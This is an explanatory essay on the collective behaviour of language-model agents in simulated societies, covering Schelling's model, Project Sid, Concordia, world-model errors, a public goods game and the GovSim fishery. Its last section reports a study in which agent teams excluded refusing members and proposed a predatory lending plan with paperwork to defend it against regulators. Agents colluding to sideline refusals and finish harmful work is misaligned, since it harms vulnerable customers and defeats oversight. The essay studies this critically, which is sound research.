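# Aligning the collective behaviour of AI agents in simulated societies

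## Simulated societies, their rules and the behaviour nobody scripted

A simulated society is an artificial world in which many agents act over time and affect one another, and nobody scripts the group's behaviour in advance. Social scientists have built such worlds since around 1970 to study how large patterns arise from small decisions. Since 2023, researchers have also populated them with language models that have memory and tools, partly to find out how AI systems behave in groups before anyone relies on them elsewhere. Aligning a society's collective behaviour means getting an acceptable outcome for the society as a whole, for example that the population survives or that a few agents do not end up with all the wealth. This is a different task from making each agent behave well or getting the world's rules right.

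### Schelling's board

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. A counter is content if at least half the counters on the eight squares around it share its colour. The player moves each discontented counter to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the counter leaves and the one it joins, so other counters may become discontented and have to move too. The game stops when every counter is content.

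At the start, 43 counters fell short, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were its own colour (53 per cent for one colour, 46 for the other). At the end, the averages were about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling worked through the same starting board in a different order, the colours separated even more, and two-thirds of the counters had no neighbour of the other colour.

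The demands did not require any segregation, since a checkerboard pattern would satisfy every counter. But the moves do not lead to that pattern, because a counter that joins others of its colour makes them more likely to stay and makes the like-coloured neighbours it left more likely to move. When counters demanded that about one-third of their neighbours share their colour, like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to one. When they demanded one-half, the ratio was four to one or more. Schelling attributed this steep rise to three compounding effects. A higher demand makes more counters discontented at the start, packs like colours more tightly with each move, and makes more of the previously content counters discontented.

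The board has all the parts of a larger simulated society. An *agent* is a system that observes, decides and acts in pursuit of a goal; a counter barely meets this definition. The *simulator* holds the state of the world and works out the results of the agents' actions. Here it is the board and the player's hand. The *simulator's rules* are the constraints it enforces whatever the agents intend. Here, each square holds at most one counter, and counters can move only into empty squares. The demand for like neighbours belongs to the agents, though it is easy to confuse with the simulator's rules in a hand-coded model, where the same person writes both. A *collective outcome* is a property of the whole society, such as the average share of like neighbours. It is *emergent* if it arises from the agents' interaction and nobody wrote it into the simulator or any single agent. A *run* is one complete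 play from a starting state and a random seed (the number that fixes the chance events). Schelling found that the order of moves strongly affected the particular pattern but had much less effect on its general character.

Schelling also warned against inferring individual preferences from the final pattern. In another version, each counter needed three like neighbours out of eight and was indifferent to the other colour. The finished board looked much the same, with just over 75 per cent like neighbours, so an observer who saw only the pattern could not have told whether the rule required parity between the colours or only a few neighbours of the same colour. Schelling concluded that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results".

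Schelling's model has limited use as an account of real cities. Schelling himself allowed that organised discrimination and economic sorting might matter more than the individual choices he was modelling. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. The model is still relevant here because it proves that individual choices can produce an outcome nobody wants.

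### From sugar to language models

*Growing Artificial Societies* (Epstein and Axtell, 1996) describes Sugarscape, a program in which agents live on a landscape of sugar, each with its own eyesight and metabolism. An agent looks as far as it can, goes to the richest spot it sees and eats. Every move burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. These rules and a few additions produced a surprising range of collective behaviour. Adding seasons led to migration and hibernation, and adding a second resource, spice, and letting agents trade produced a market. Agents that started on a landscape with two sugar peaks formed two culturally distinct tribes, which later fought.

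With sexual reproduction switched on, the population dwindled and crashed in some runs, while in others it could outgrow its food and cause ecological collapse. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, a highly skewed distribution of wealth appeared in run after run, under many variations of the rules and the environment. That made inequality easier to predict than population collapse, which depended on the run.

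In both models the programmer had listed everything an agent could do. Language models loosened that limit. A language model on its own only produces text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain that it becomes an agent through a *harness*, code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person intervening between steps.

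In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 such agents into Smallville, a small town they had laid out by hand, with houses, a café and a park. Each agent started with one paragraph about its job and relationships, and ran on the language model then behind ChatGPT. The harness kept a *memory stream*, a list in plain English of everything the agent had perceived. That list soon grew too long for the model to read at once, so the harness scored each memory from 0 to 1 on recency, importance and relevance to the present situation, added the three scores, and showed the model the highest-scoring memories. Two or three times a game day, it also asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, and stored them with the other memories for use in planning.

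The researchers then gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third agent, Klaus. Over two game days, Isabella invited the customers she met, Maria helped decorate and invited Klaus, and five agents turned up at the right time. In an ordinary video game, someone would have had to script each character's part. The spread of the invitation and the turnout are emergent in the sense above, but the idea of a party is not, because the researchers supplied it.

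*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, ran groups of between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the block-building game Minecraft. In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality and the same instruction, to survive and build an efficient village, became farmers, miners, guards, blacksmiths and other specialists within twenty minutes. When the researchers removed the module that tracks what other agents intend, their roles became alike and did not last. In another experiment, a written law required 25 agents to put a fifth of their goods into a community chest, and on average they did. Three more agents campaigned against the tax. After a vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, payments fell to 9 per cent. Where the researchers froze the law despite the agents' complaints, payments stayed level, which is good evidence that the change in the law caused the fall.

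The best-known result, the spread of a religion, has weaker support. Twenty priests were instructed to convert others to the parody faith of Pastafarianism in a world of 500 agents, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. The result comes from a single run, and an agent counted as an indirect convert merely for saying "pasta" or "spaghetti".

The word "emergent" needs more care here than it did on Schelling's board, where the counters had no concept of segregation. Language models have learned from many texts about taxes, elections and churches. *Project Sid* acknowledges that agents built on models trained on human writing therefore cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing. The particular way a group of agents uses this knowledge can still emerge.

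The studies from 2026 run for longer. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that could make payments and spent about twelve weeks on the open internet, where they earned a first outside income. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated runs of a closed world of 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it writes for itself. In these runs, the network of contacts shrank to lasting pairs. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five worlds for 15 days in *Emergence World*, keeping roles and rules identical and changing only the underlying language models. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population.

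### The rule and the things that live under it

If identical rules can lead to such different outcomes, it helps to separate a world's rules from what happens under them. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous alignment writer janus argued that a language model like GPT is best understood as a rule that carries a text forward step by step, much as the laws of physics carry the universe forward. The characters in the text, which janus called *simulacra*, differ from that rule as people differ from physical laws. Physical laws apply everywhere and at all times and have no goals, whereas a person exists in one place for a while and can care about something while still obeying those laws. What a simulacrum is like depends on the opening text and on chance as well as on the rule, so the same model can continue a story about a saint or a swindler equally well.

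A society of language-model agents has this structure at two levels. A language model runs each character, and another program, such as the Minecraft server, runs the world where the characters meet. For a society, "simulator" means the program that runs the world, whether somebody wrote its rules by hand or, in a learned environment, a neural network learned them from data.

A later post, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, used janus's picture to argue that systems that are primarily simulators carry only a mild to moderate risk of misalignment, because they model a wide range of human values and do not optimise hard for a few. One reader objected that humans have goals of their own, so a simulator that produces human-like characters does not necessarily produce aligned ones. The authors agreed, and said their claim covered only the danger of unbounded optimisation towards alien goals.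 The objection also applies to simulated societies, since a faithful simulation of people would include their feuds and bank runs.

Whether a simulator's rules are right is a separate question from whether the agents' collective behaviour under those rules is acceptable. The rules are right if the simulated world works as its designers intended, or as the place it represents works.

On Schelling's board, we might call an outcome "acceptable" if the colours are well mixed. His own runs followed the rules correctly, with no two counters sharing a square and every move going into an empty one, but the colours still separated. Now suppose a programmer codes the same game with a mistake that makes the program reject every move. The counters stay where they were randomly placed, with about half of each counter's neighbours sharing its colour. This outcome is acceptable even though the program is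 faulty, and fixing the fault would bring the segregation back.

Simulators sometimes malfunction. *Project Sid*'s runs with over 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server, and agents occasionally stopped responding. The researchers based their analysis of culture on the 500-agent run instead.

Laws that the agents live under belong to the second question, although people also call them rules. The tax in *Project Sid* was part of a written constitution, which agents could campaign against and amend. In *Emergence World*, by contrast, the restriction of voting to the town hall is a simulator's rule, because the software blocks any attempt to vote elsewhere, whatever the agent has reasoned or said. An *institution* is a rule about conduct together with the means of monitoring and enforcing it, and whether agents follow it is one of the things researchers have to find out.

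### What Lee and colleagues require of a society

Schelling's board is a simulated society by the definition at the start, though a very minimal one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition that requires four properties.

The first is *individualised objectives*. Each agent must have interests that it can pursue even against other agents or against the system as a whole. The objectives need not differ: traders who all want profit qualify. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one piece of software do not, because their roles exist only to serve the common product. Next come *rules and governance*, a shared structure that settles which actions are allowed, what information is visible, how disputes end and what a violation costs. Agents that run into each other on the open internet, with no common protocol, lack it. (This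 property covers simulator's rules and institutions together.)

*Autonomy* means that the agents make most of the decisions themselves. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange lack it because they carry out strategies their owners set, and Lee and colleagues would call the result a society of trading firms. The last property, *scale and complexity*, requires a large population whose members keep interacting and changing one another over time. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few, while chatbots with billions of users are numerous enough but form no lasting ties with each other.

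Lee and colleagues argue that no valid society in this sense exists yet, and they describe what several systems lack. Smallville's agents are autonomous, but they share cooperative goals and are too few. AgentSociety, a simulation with 10,000 agents, has the scale, but its agents are also cooperative and its designers fixed the governance. In experimental markets where language models act as competing firms, the objectives do conflict, but often only two firms take part and the protocol is rigid. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large and open-ended, but it is unclear from its public posts how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users steer them.

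Lee and colleagues make a reasonable case for the systems they examine, but those do not include *Project Sid* or *Emergence World*. Both have a fair claim to some of the properties, since their agents vote on rules that then take effect. Lee and colleagues also do not say how many agents or how much autonomy a system needs, and they leave making the properties measurable to future work. Until somebody does that work, the claim that no existing system qualifies is hard to test. A system that falls short of the standard can still produce a bad collective outcome. Schelling's counters have no autonomy in this sense, yet they segregate every time the demand is set at one-half.

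## Tracing an outcome to the rules, the agents or their interaction

A simulated society may collapse because the simulator is faulty, because the agents behave badly, or because agents and rules that each work well elsewhere fail together. These causes need different repairs, so the first step is to identify the cause. *Emergence World* compared five worlds that differed only in their language models. Its results suggest that the agents mattered a great deal under those rules, but they could not show whether the agents would matter as much under other rules, because all five worlds used the same ones.

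### Three kinds of simulator

Where to look for a fault depends on how the simulator works out the results of actions. In Schelling's model, Sugarscape and Minecraft, people wrote the rules by hand. According to Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, models built from expert knowledge are interpretable, need little computation in simple worlds, and offer guarantees as long as their assumptions hold. They break when the assumptions fail, and they handle complicated dynamics poorly. A hand-written simulator is also easy to check against records. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, replayed 33,279 games of Diplomacy, a board game of armies and alliances, through a program containing its rules, and the program reproduced 99.7 per cent of them exactly.

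In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, a language model can decide the outcomes of agents' actions in place of fixed rules. The idea comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which one player, the game master, describes the world and decides what happens when the other players try to do something. Concordia's agents state in ordinary English what they want to do. *A library for generative social simulation*, the project's page, says the game master acts "like a narrator in an interactive story". In a physical setting, the game master checks whether the action is plausible and describes its effects.

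*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) describes how a turn works. The game master updates its records and sends the agent an observation. The agent responds with an attempted action, such as buying the last loaf in the bakery. The game master then reasons in several written steps to produce an event statement, which determines what happened. For example, the baker might have already sold the loaf. The game master updates its records again and can check whether the event affected anyone else. In a later Concordia study, *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a separate component decided which agents each action affected and how.

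Designers can fix some of the game master's decisions in code. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a game master assembled from parts that combine Python code with calls to a language model. Code can count the money while the language model judges whether an apology worked. Where the code leaves an outcome open, the language model decides it without a written rule, so the same attempt may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Vezhnevets and colleagues also note that people use such systems for different purposes. Someone who wants a good story may prefer a satisfying result to a consistent one, but a game master set up that way is poorly suited to testing whether a society would survive.

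A learned world model has no written rules. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of a world until it can predict what comes next from the present situation and the actions taken. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, did this with 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a video game in which two teams of two cars try to knock a ball into a goal. Their model takes the key presses of all four players and generates four matching video views of the game at 20 frames a second, without running the game's code. Learned models can pick up dynamics that no expert could write down, but Cavolowsky warns that they are hard to interpret and verify. Small errors can also grow over many steps. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, distinguish predicting a single step from producing a long sequence that still obeys the world's laws, and a simulated society needs the long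 sequence.

### What a learned simulator can get wrong

Whatever its kind, a simulator has to supply the same thing, which in the notation of probability is

p(next state | state, action 1, ..., action n)

This is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what all n agents do. The formula takes all the actions together because the effect of one can depend on the others. In Diplomacy, for example, seven players write secret orders that take effect simultaneously, so whether an army advances can depend on an order its owner has not seen. A hand-written simulator computes the result from code that a person can read, while a learned simulator estimates it from recordings and can make errors that look like social behaviour.

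One error is to credit a change to the wrong agent. *ActionParty* (Pondaven, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that even Veo 3, a leading video generator, struggled with a prompt that told a triangle to move one way and a square another. The researchers trained models on 46 simple two-dimensional games with up to seven characters. A model that received the players' actions as text moved the characters as commanded only 15.8 per cent of the time. Their own model, which keeps a separate record of each character's position and lets that record draw only on that character's actions, did so 77.9 per cent of the time.

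Mistaken identity does not explain every miss, since the text-controlled model also made about a third of the characters disappear. But Pondaven and colleagues tested the link directly in a two-player game, and accuracy fell from 87.2 to 5.2 per cent when they removed the restriction that ties each character's record to its own actions.

Other multiplayer models distinguish between players in different ways. According to *WanToFight* (2026), Solaris, a model of two-player Minecraft, adds a learned identity tag for each player. *Gamma-World* (2026) gives the agents identities that are all equally far from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that any two agents can trade places. That model went from two players to four without further training. Interchangeable places matter in a simulated society because a simulator that treats its fourth slot differently from its first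 could put an agent at a disadvantage solely because of its slot.

Gaps in the recordings cause a different error. A Rocket League player has nine keys in MIRA's data, which gives 512 possible key combinations for one player and about 69 billion for four. At the model's ten steps a second, 10,000 hours of recordings contain 360 million steps. Many of the combinations are pointless, but the recordings cannot contain most of what four players might do at once. The model can handle situations missing from the recordings only if it has learned how actions produce their effects.

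*AnyGoal* (2026) shows that a model can predict its training data perfectly while ignoring the actions, so low error on the recordings doesn't prove that the model has learned what the actions do. Suppose every recorded driver brakes at a red light. A model can predict these recordings correctly by learning that cars stop at red lights, without learning what the brake pedal does. It will then wrongly predict that a car stops when a new driver doesn't brake.

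Several results support this. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained to simulate text-based environments made less reliable predictions when agents behaved differently from those in the training data, and that training on a mixture of agents helped. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, warn of the same problem with several agents, where limited data can cause large errors that mislead the agents trained on the model. Hu and colleagues found that a single-player version of MIRA rendered rare actions less faithfully than common ones. MIRA also tends to let an untouched ball gather speed and roll towards a goal, because the bots that produced the recordings seldom left the ball alone.

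MIRA still worked in some unfamiliar situations. No recording showed every car standing still, yet the cars stayed where they were when nobody pressed a key. The model also remained coherent with human players, who press keys more slowly and less regularly than the bots. In rare cases, one player's view turned into noise, typically after the player did something the bots never did, such as parking inside the goal. The view recovered within moments. Unfamiliar behaviour is therefore a reason to retest a learned simulator, though it does not always make the simulator fail.

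Many world models take the actions of only one agent. All the others become part of the scenery, and the model has to guess what they will do. Ni and colleagues write the resulting prediction as an average over everything the others might do:

p(next state | history, own action) = sum over the others' actions of p(others' actions | history, own action) × p(next state | history, all actions)

The term for the others' actions describes the agents, while the term that takes all actions as given describes the world. A model that learns only the average mixes the two, so its predictions go wrong if someone later replaces the other agents, even though the world has not changed.

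To see how much this costs, Ni and colleagues trained a language model on Diplomacy and asked it for the whole next board. With every player's orders it was right 65.1 per cent of the time, and with one player's orders 20.8 per cent. In the movement phases, when armies meet, the figures were 30.8 and 1.8 per cent. Simply carrying out the one player's orders and assuming that everyone else did nothing scored 1.9. Larger models and longer histories helped little, and agents that planned with such models overestimated their chances of success. (Even the 65.1 per cent is modest for a game whose rules leave nothing to chance once the orders are known.)

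The loss was smaller on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. The model predicted the direction of the price correctly 65.5 per cent of the time when it had all the orders and 60.2 per cent when it had only one trader's. The gap was small partly because that trader's large order could move the price by itself. Treating other agents as part of the background harms prediction most where their choices decide the result, as they normally do in a society.

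The remaining error arises when one model simulates both the world and its inhabitants. MIRA has a mild form of it. The bots in its recordings open almost every match by boosting towards the ball. The model reproduces this habit as part of the world, so it sometimes boosts a human player's car at kick-off when the player has not pressed the key. In about forty minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded.

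When a language model narrates the simulation as game master, it may share the agents' biases. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives an example of how bias in the agents alone can hide a policy's effect. Suppose a policy raises the share of people who think cooperation is worthwhile from a quarter to three-quarters. People cooperate only when they think it is worthwhile, so cooperation rises from 25 to 75 per cent. If simulated people hold the same beliefs but run on a model that always cooperates, because its training rewarded helpfulness, their cooperation stays at 100 per cent and the policy appears to have no effect.

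If the game master runs on the same model as the agents, it may also tend to let friendly proposals succeed. The record would then show cooperative agents doing well in a world that rewards cooperation, and the agents' behaviour and its outcomes would seem to confirm each other. The claim about the game master is inferred from Concordia's design, in which language models can run both the agents and the game master. It would be easy to test by keeping the agents the same and running the game master on a different model.

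### Who sees what, and who acts when

A simulator can compute the result of every action correctly and still shape the outcome through what it shows the agents and the order in which they act. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) makes both choices explicit. It defines a social simulation as a *Markov game*, a model in which several agents act and the next state depends only on the present state and their actions.

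Each step of the game has five parts. A visibility mechanism determines what each agent observes. A scheduler picks the agents that may act. Each of those agents uses its language model to choose an action based on its observation and its mental state (memory, beliefs and preferences). The mental states then update. Finally, a transition function produces the next state of the environment and of the network that connects the agents. The environment includes institutions as well as the physical setting, and outside events can enter at any step. The game's definition also includes the starting conditions, such as who exists, who is connected to whom and who knows what, and reward functions that turn incentives and enforcement into consequences for each agent.

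The scheduler, which sets the order in which agents act, can create a social class on its own. In a hypothetical society, ten equally greedy agents share six sacks of grain a day, and each takes one sack at its turn if any are left. If the program always calls the agents in the same order, agents 1 to 6 eat every day and agents 7 to 10 starve. If it shuffles the order each morning, every agent eats on about six days in ten. Someone who saw only the fixed-order version might report that an elite had emerged and look for the cause in the agents' personalities, when the cause was the order in which the program called them.

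Concordia lets the user choose when agents act. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe one engine in which all agents act at once, as traders might, another in which they take turns, as in conversation, and a mode in which any agent can act at any time, as on social media.

What agents can see can mislead in the same way. Li and Tao point out that many simulations introduce an event by writing it into the agents' prompts, which assumes that agents are aware of information as soon as it exists. If every agent starts with a rumour in its prompt that a bank is failing, the rumour doesn't need to spread, so a panic on the first day reveals little about how panics spread. Similarly, a group of agents may appear to polarise by choice when a recommendation algorithm selects which posts they see.

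Li and Tao argue a position and report no experiment of their own, so they do not show how often these choices determine a result. That probably varies, since on Schelling's board the colours separated regardless of the order of moves.

Li and Tao also answer two objections. Some researchers think the agents are the main limitation, and that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies by themselves. Li and Tao reply that a better agent still does not settle what information reaches it or how anyone enforces a rule. Others worry that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older models and leave the language models with little influence on the results. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and turn-taking code, where few people check them. This second reply is convincing for tracing an outcome, because researchers cannot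 deliberately vary a rule they do not know is there.

### The swap test

Li and Tao recommend varying one component at a time and reporting the spread of results over many runs. The simplest way to begin is with a swap test: keep the world fixed and change the agents, then keep the agents fixed and change the world. Suppose an operator has two worlds, A and B, and two sets of agents, X and Y, and counts how often each combination collapses. (The figures are invented.)

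| | Agents X | Agents Y | Effect of replacing X with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10% of runs | 60% of runs | +50 points |
| World B | 15% of runs | 20% of runs | +5 points |
| Effect of moving from A to B | +5 points | −40 points | |

Someone who tested only in world A would blame agents Y, which collapse six times as often as X. Someone who tested only agents Y would blame world A, because moving to B removes two-thirds of the collapses. Both have measured correctly. But if Y simply added 50 points of risk and world B added 5, then Y in B should collapse in 65 per cent of runs, and it collapses in 20. The missing 45 points belong to the combination of Y with A. Statisticians call this an *interaction*: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. (It is a different thing from agents interacting with one another, though that is often what lies behind it.)

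An operator who already uses agents X gains nothing by moving to B and may lose a little. This does not show in the averages across both sets of agents, where B looks much safer than A, with 17.5 per cent of runs collapsing against 35 per cent.

With 100 runs of each combination, the 45-point figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The 5-point differences have margins of about 10 points and could easily be due to chance. The operator would need around 440 runs each of X and Y in world B to distinguish their 5-point difference from zero.

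The operator could now repair the outcome for Y in A by replacing the agents or changing the world. Knowing which part of A is responsible would help the operator choose. Perhaps A calls agents in a fixed order and Y hoards whenever it finds a store empty. The operator could test this by giving A the scheduler from B and changing nothing else. The same method works for the world's visibility, starting conditions and transition function, and for the agents' memory, instructions and underlying model.

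Swapping the agents or the rules helps explain an outcome only if the other stays the same. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, with a Concordia simulation of a similar house-building world. The comparison is useful for seeing what each method produces. But in the Concordia version a game master decides the outcome of each attempt, so the world changes as well as the agents, and either change could explain a difference in results.

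Swaps are harder to interpret when the simulator is learned. If engineers trained world A on recordings of X, its predictions may be less accurate for Y, and some of Y's collapses may be simulator errors. If a hand-written version of the world exists, running Y there would show which collapses are errors. Ni and colleagues used the Diplomacy program in this way to check the outcomes of orders that no player had given. If a single language model drives both the agents and the game master, replacing it changes both at once, so the operator has to replace it in each role separately.

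### Proof by inspection

All of this takes many runs. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) argues that a less laborious approach, proving from a simulator's design that whatever it simulates will be safe, is out of reach for simulated *optimisers*. These are systems that steer the world towards states they prefer. Marks starts from janus's picture of a language model as a simulator of characters, and seeks a guarantee that every optimiser among the characters ranks possible worlds in the same order as a chosen target, such as a particular human.

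The argument's first premise is that simulating an optimiser amounts to creating one. Marks can therefore use a result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff about agents that build other agents. In their setup, an agent A1 builds an agent A0 in a closed, deterministic world that A1 knows completely. Every outcome either meets a goal G or does not. A0 takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action leads to G, and A1 can confirm this by reading A0's design.

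To establish that A0's actions will lead to G, A1 must also prove that whatever A0's axioms prove is true. If A0 uses the same axioms as A1, then A1 has to prove its own axioms sound. Löb's theorem rules this out for consistent axioms. It states that if a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that sentence for every P could therefore prove every P, including the false ones, and would be inconsistent. This difficulty is known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

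Marks calls the proof impossible in the abstract but in the body of the paper says only that it "might be impossible", and the weaker claim is right. A known, deterministic and closed world makes the prover's task easier, so assuming one does not weaken the result. The assumption about how A0 reasons limits the result much more, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, and A1 could therefore trust a creation that reasons with weaker axioms. Agents built on language models also do not wait for a formal proof before they act, so the theorem does not describe them directly.

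The theorem blocks general trust in another reasoner that is just as powerful, but people can still prove particular facts about a simulator. For example, anyone who reads a correct program for Schelling's board can prove that two counters will never share a square. Even a successful proof would not establish a society's outcome, because Marks is concerned with the preferences of the simulated agents. In the grain example, all ten agents want the same thing, and four of them starve because of the order in which the program calls them.

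As a substitute for proof, Marks proposes *Partial Simulation Extrapolation*. A small simulator, too limited to contain a dangerous optimiser, first runs the prompt together with a description of the preferences that any optimiser should have. An evaluator, which is a character in the small simulator, judges the result, and the prompt goes to the full simulator only if the evaluator approves. Marks says this could fail if the evaluator is too weak to represent what the full simulator will produce, or if behaviour changes abruptly as simulations become more complex. Marks leaves the question of how serious these problems are to experiment.

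For a society, the equivalent would be to try a few hundred agents before running a million. Li and Tao suggest that this is also likely to be unreliable, because a rare subgroup or a few very well-connected agents can set off a cascade, and a small trial may contain neither.

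## Why well-behaved agents can add up to a bad outcome

Ten agents each hold 10 units of money that belong to ten different users. Each agent decides how much to put into a common pot. The simulator triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, so a contributed unit brings 0.3 back to the user who gave it and 0.3 to each of the other nine. A user therefore ends with

10 − own contribution + 0.3 × (sum of all ten contributions)

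Suppose every agent faithfully serves its own user. Each unit an agent contributes leaves that user 0.7 worse off, whatever the other agents do, so every agent keeps everything and every user ends with 10. If every agent contributed everything, every user would end with 30. If only one agent contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, its user ends with 3 and the other users with 13. If one agent keeps everything while the other nine contribute everything, its user ends with 37 and the other users with 27.

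Economists call this a public goods game, a kind of *social dilemma* in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if they all act that way. An examiner who tested the agents one at a time could fault none of them, since each is honest and gets its user as much money as possible. The simulator also works as intended, and the bad outcome comes from combining these agents with this rule. If the simulator multiplied the pot by more than ten, each contributed unit would return more than one unit to the agent that contributed it, and the same agents would contribute everything.

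Agents loyal to different users will often have conflicting goals. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, treat misalignment as a property of a population and measure it as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. When a large population divides evenly among k mutually exclusive goals, this probability approaches (k − 1)/k, which is one-half for two goals and four-fifths for five. Making the agents more loyal would not reduce it, because the conflict is between their users. This probability does not measure harm. Chess players have incompatible goals and do no damage, and the ten users above all prefer 30 to 10 but still get 10.

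### A fishery with fish to spare

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation; Piatti and colleagues, 2024) puts language-model agents in a repeated social dilemma. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agents as fishers who choose their catches simultaneously, then talk freely before the next catch. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock collapses first. GovSim measures survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that the larger closed models survived more often in the original results.

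*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, most of them small or mid-sized, in a version of the fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 units of fish. Whatever they leave after each round doubles, up to the limit of 100, so together they can take 50 units a round indefinitely, and they need only 35, or 7 each. An agent that falls short and has no savings drops out for good. Although the lake can feed everyone, only 21 of the 40 runs lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving.

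Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the figure rose to 75 per cent. The increase is encouraging but could be due to chance. The p-value is 0.035 for this comparison alone and 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

In another condition, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Every run without laws ended in starvation or collapse, as did 39 of the 40 runs with laws. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but majorities approved only 3.4 per cent of these proposals. Refusing to exile a colleague would look decent in most tests of an agent's character, but here the refusals contributed to the group's starvation or collapse.

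Agents had reasons besides scruples to refuse. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved removal laws it had written 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, but 3 per cent when it named the agent that wrote the law. Presentation also affected the votes. When Rehm replayed a vote with everything else fixed, agents approved a removal 8 per cent of the time if the preview named the victim and 55 per cent if the removal would take effect only in a later crisis. Runs also failed for reasons other than the vote. When one agent could enact laws without a majority, every exile law passed, but only 15 per cent of runs succeeded.

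A shared reserve of 100 units gave the agents a less painful option. The same models that had let the group starve almost stopped proposing exile, and in ten of 40 runs they kept all five members alive by redistributing the reserve.

Cooperation among agents with equal positions is also weak evidence that agents with unequal positions will cooperate. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a commons but differ in their place in the turn order and their rights to extract. Cooperation was fragile and did not carry over from the symmetric setting. However, the agents could not talk to or punish one another, as human groups often do to protect a commons.

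### Teams that drop a constraint

Agents can also produce a bad outcome when their interests don't conflict. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. The agents in a team had different roles, communicated, and worked towards a common goal. The comparison covered 12 tasks and five models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

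Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company. The agents emailed one another as managers, specialists and interns, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to imagine the discussion, so that role-play could not explain the difference between it and the group. Language-model judges scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, defined as adherence to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

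Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans and pointed out that poorer households and some minority communities paid the most in fees and refinancing. A single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it refused to target these customers and proposed financial education instead. The team of agents scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them repeated refinancing, with paperwork to defend the plan against regulators.

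Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single Opus 4.1 agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earn top marks for ethics. Teams refused less often because willing agents stopped emailing the ones that refused and finished the job without them. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The language-model judges might have been rewarding cautious language, so Shen and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The crowdworkers were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal and to give no credit for hedging. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the language-model judges gave 0.42 and 0.85. Both groups rated the single agents higher, but the gap was smaller among the crowdworkers.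 Only one person rated each proposal, so this check doesn't measure how much people would agree with one another.

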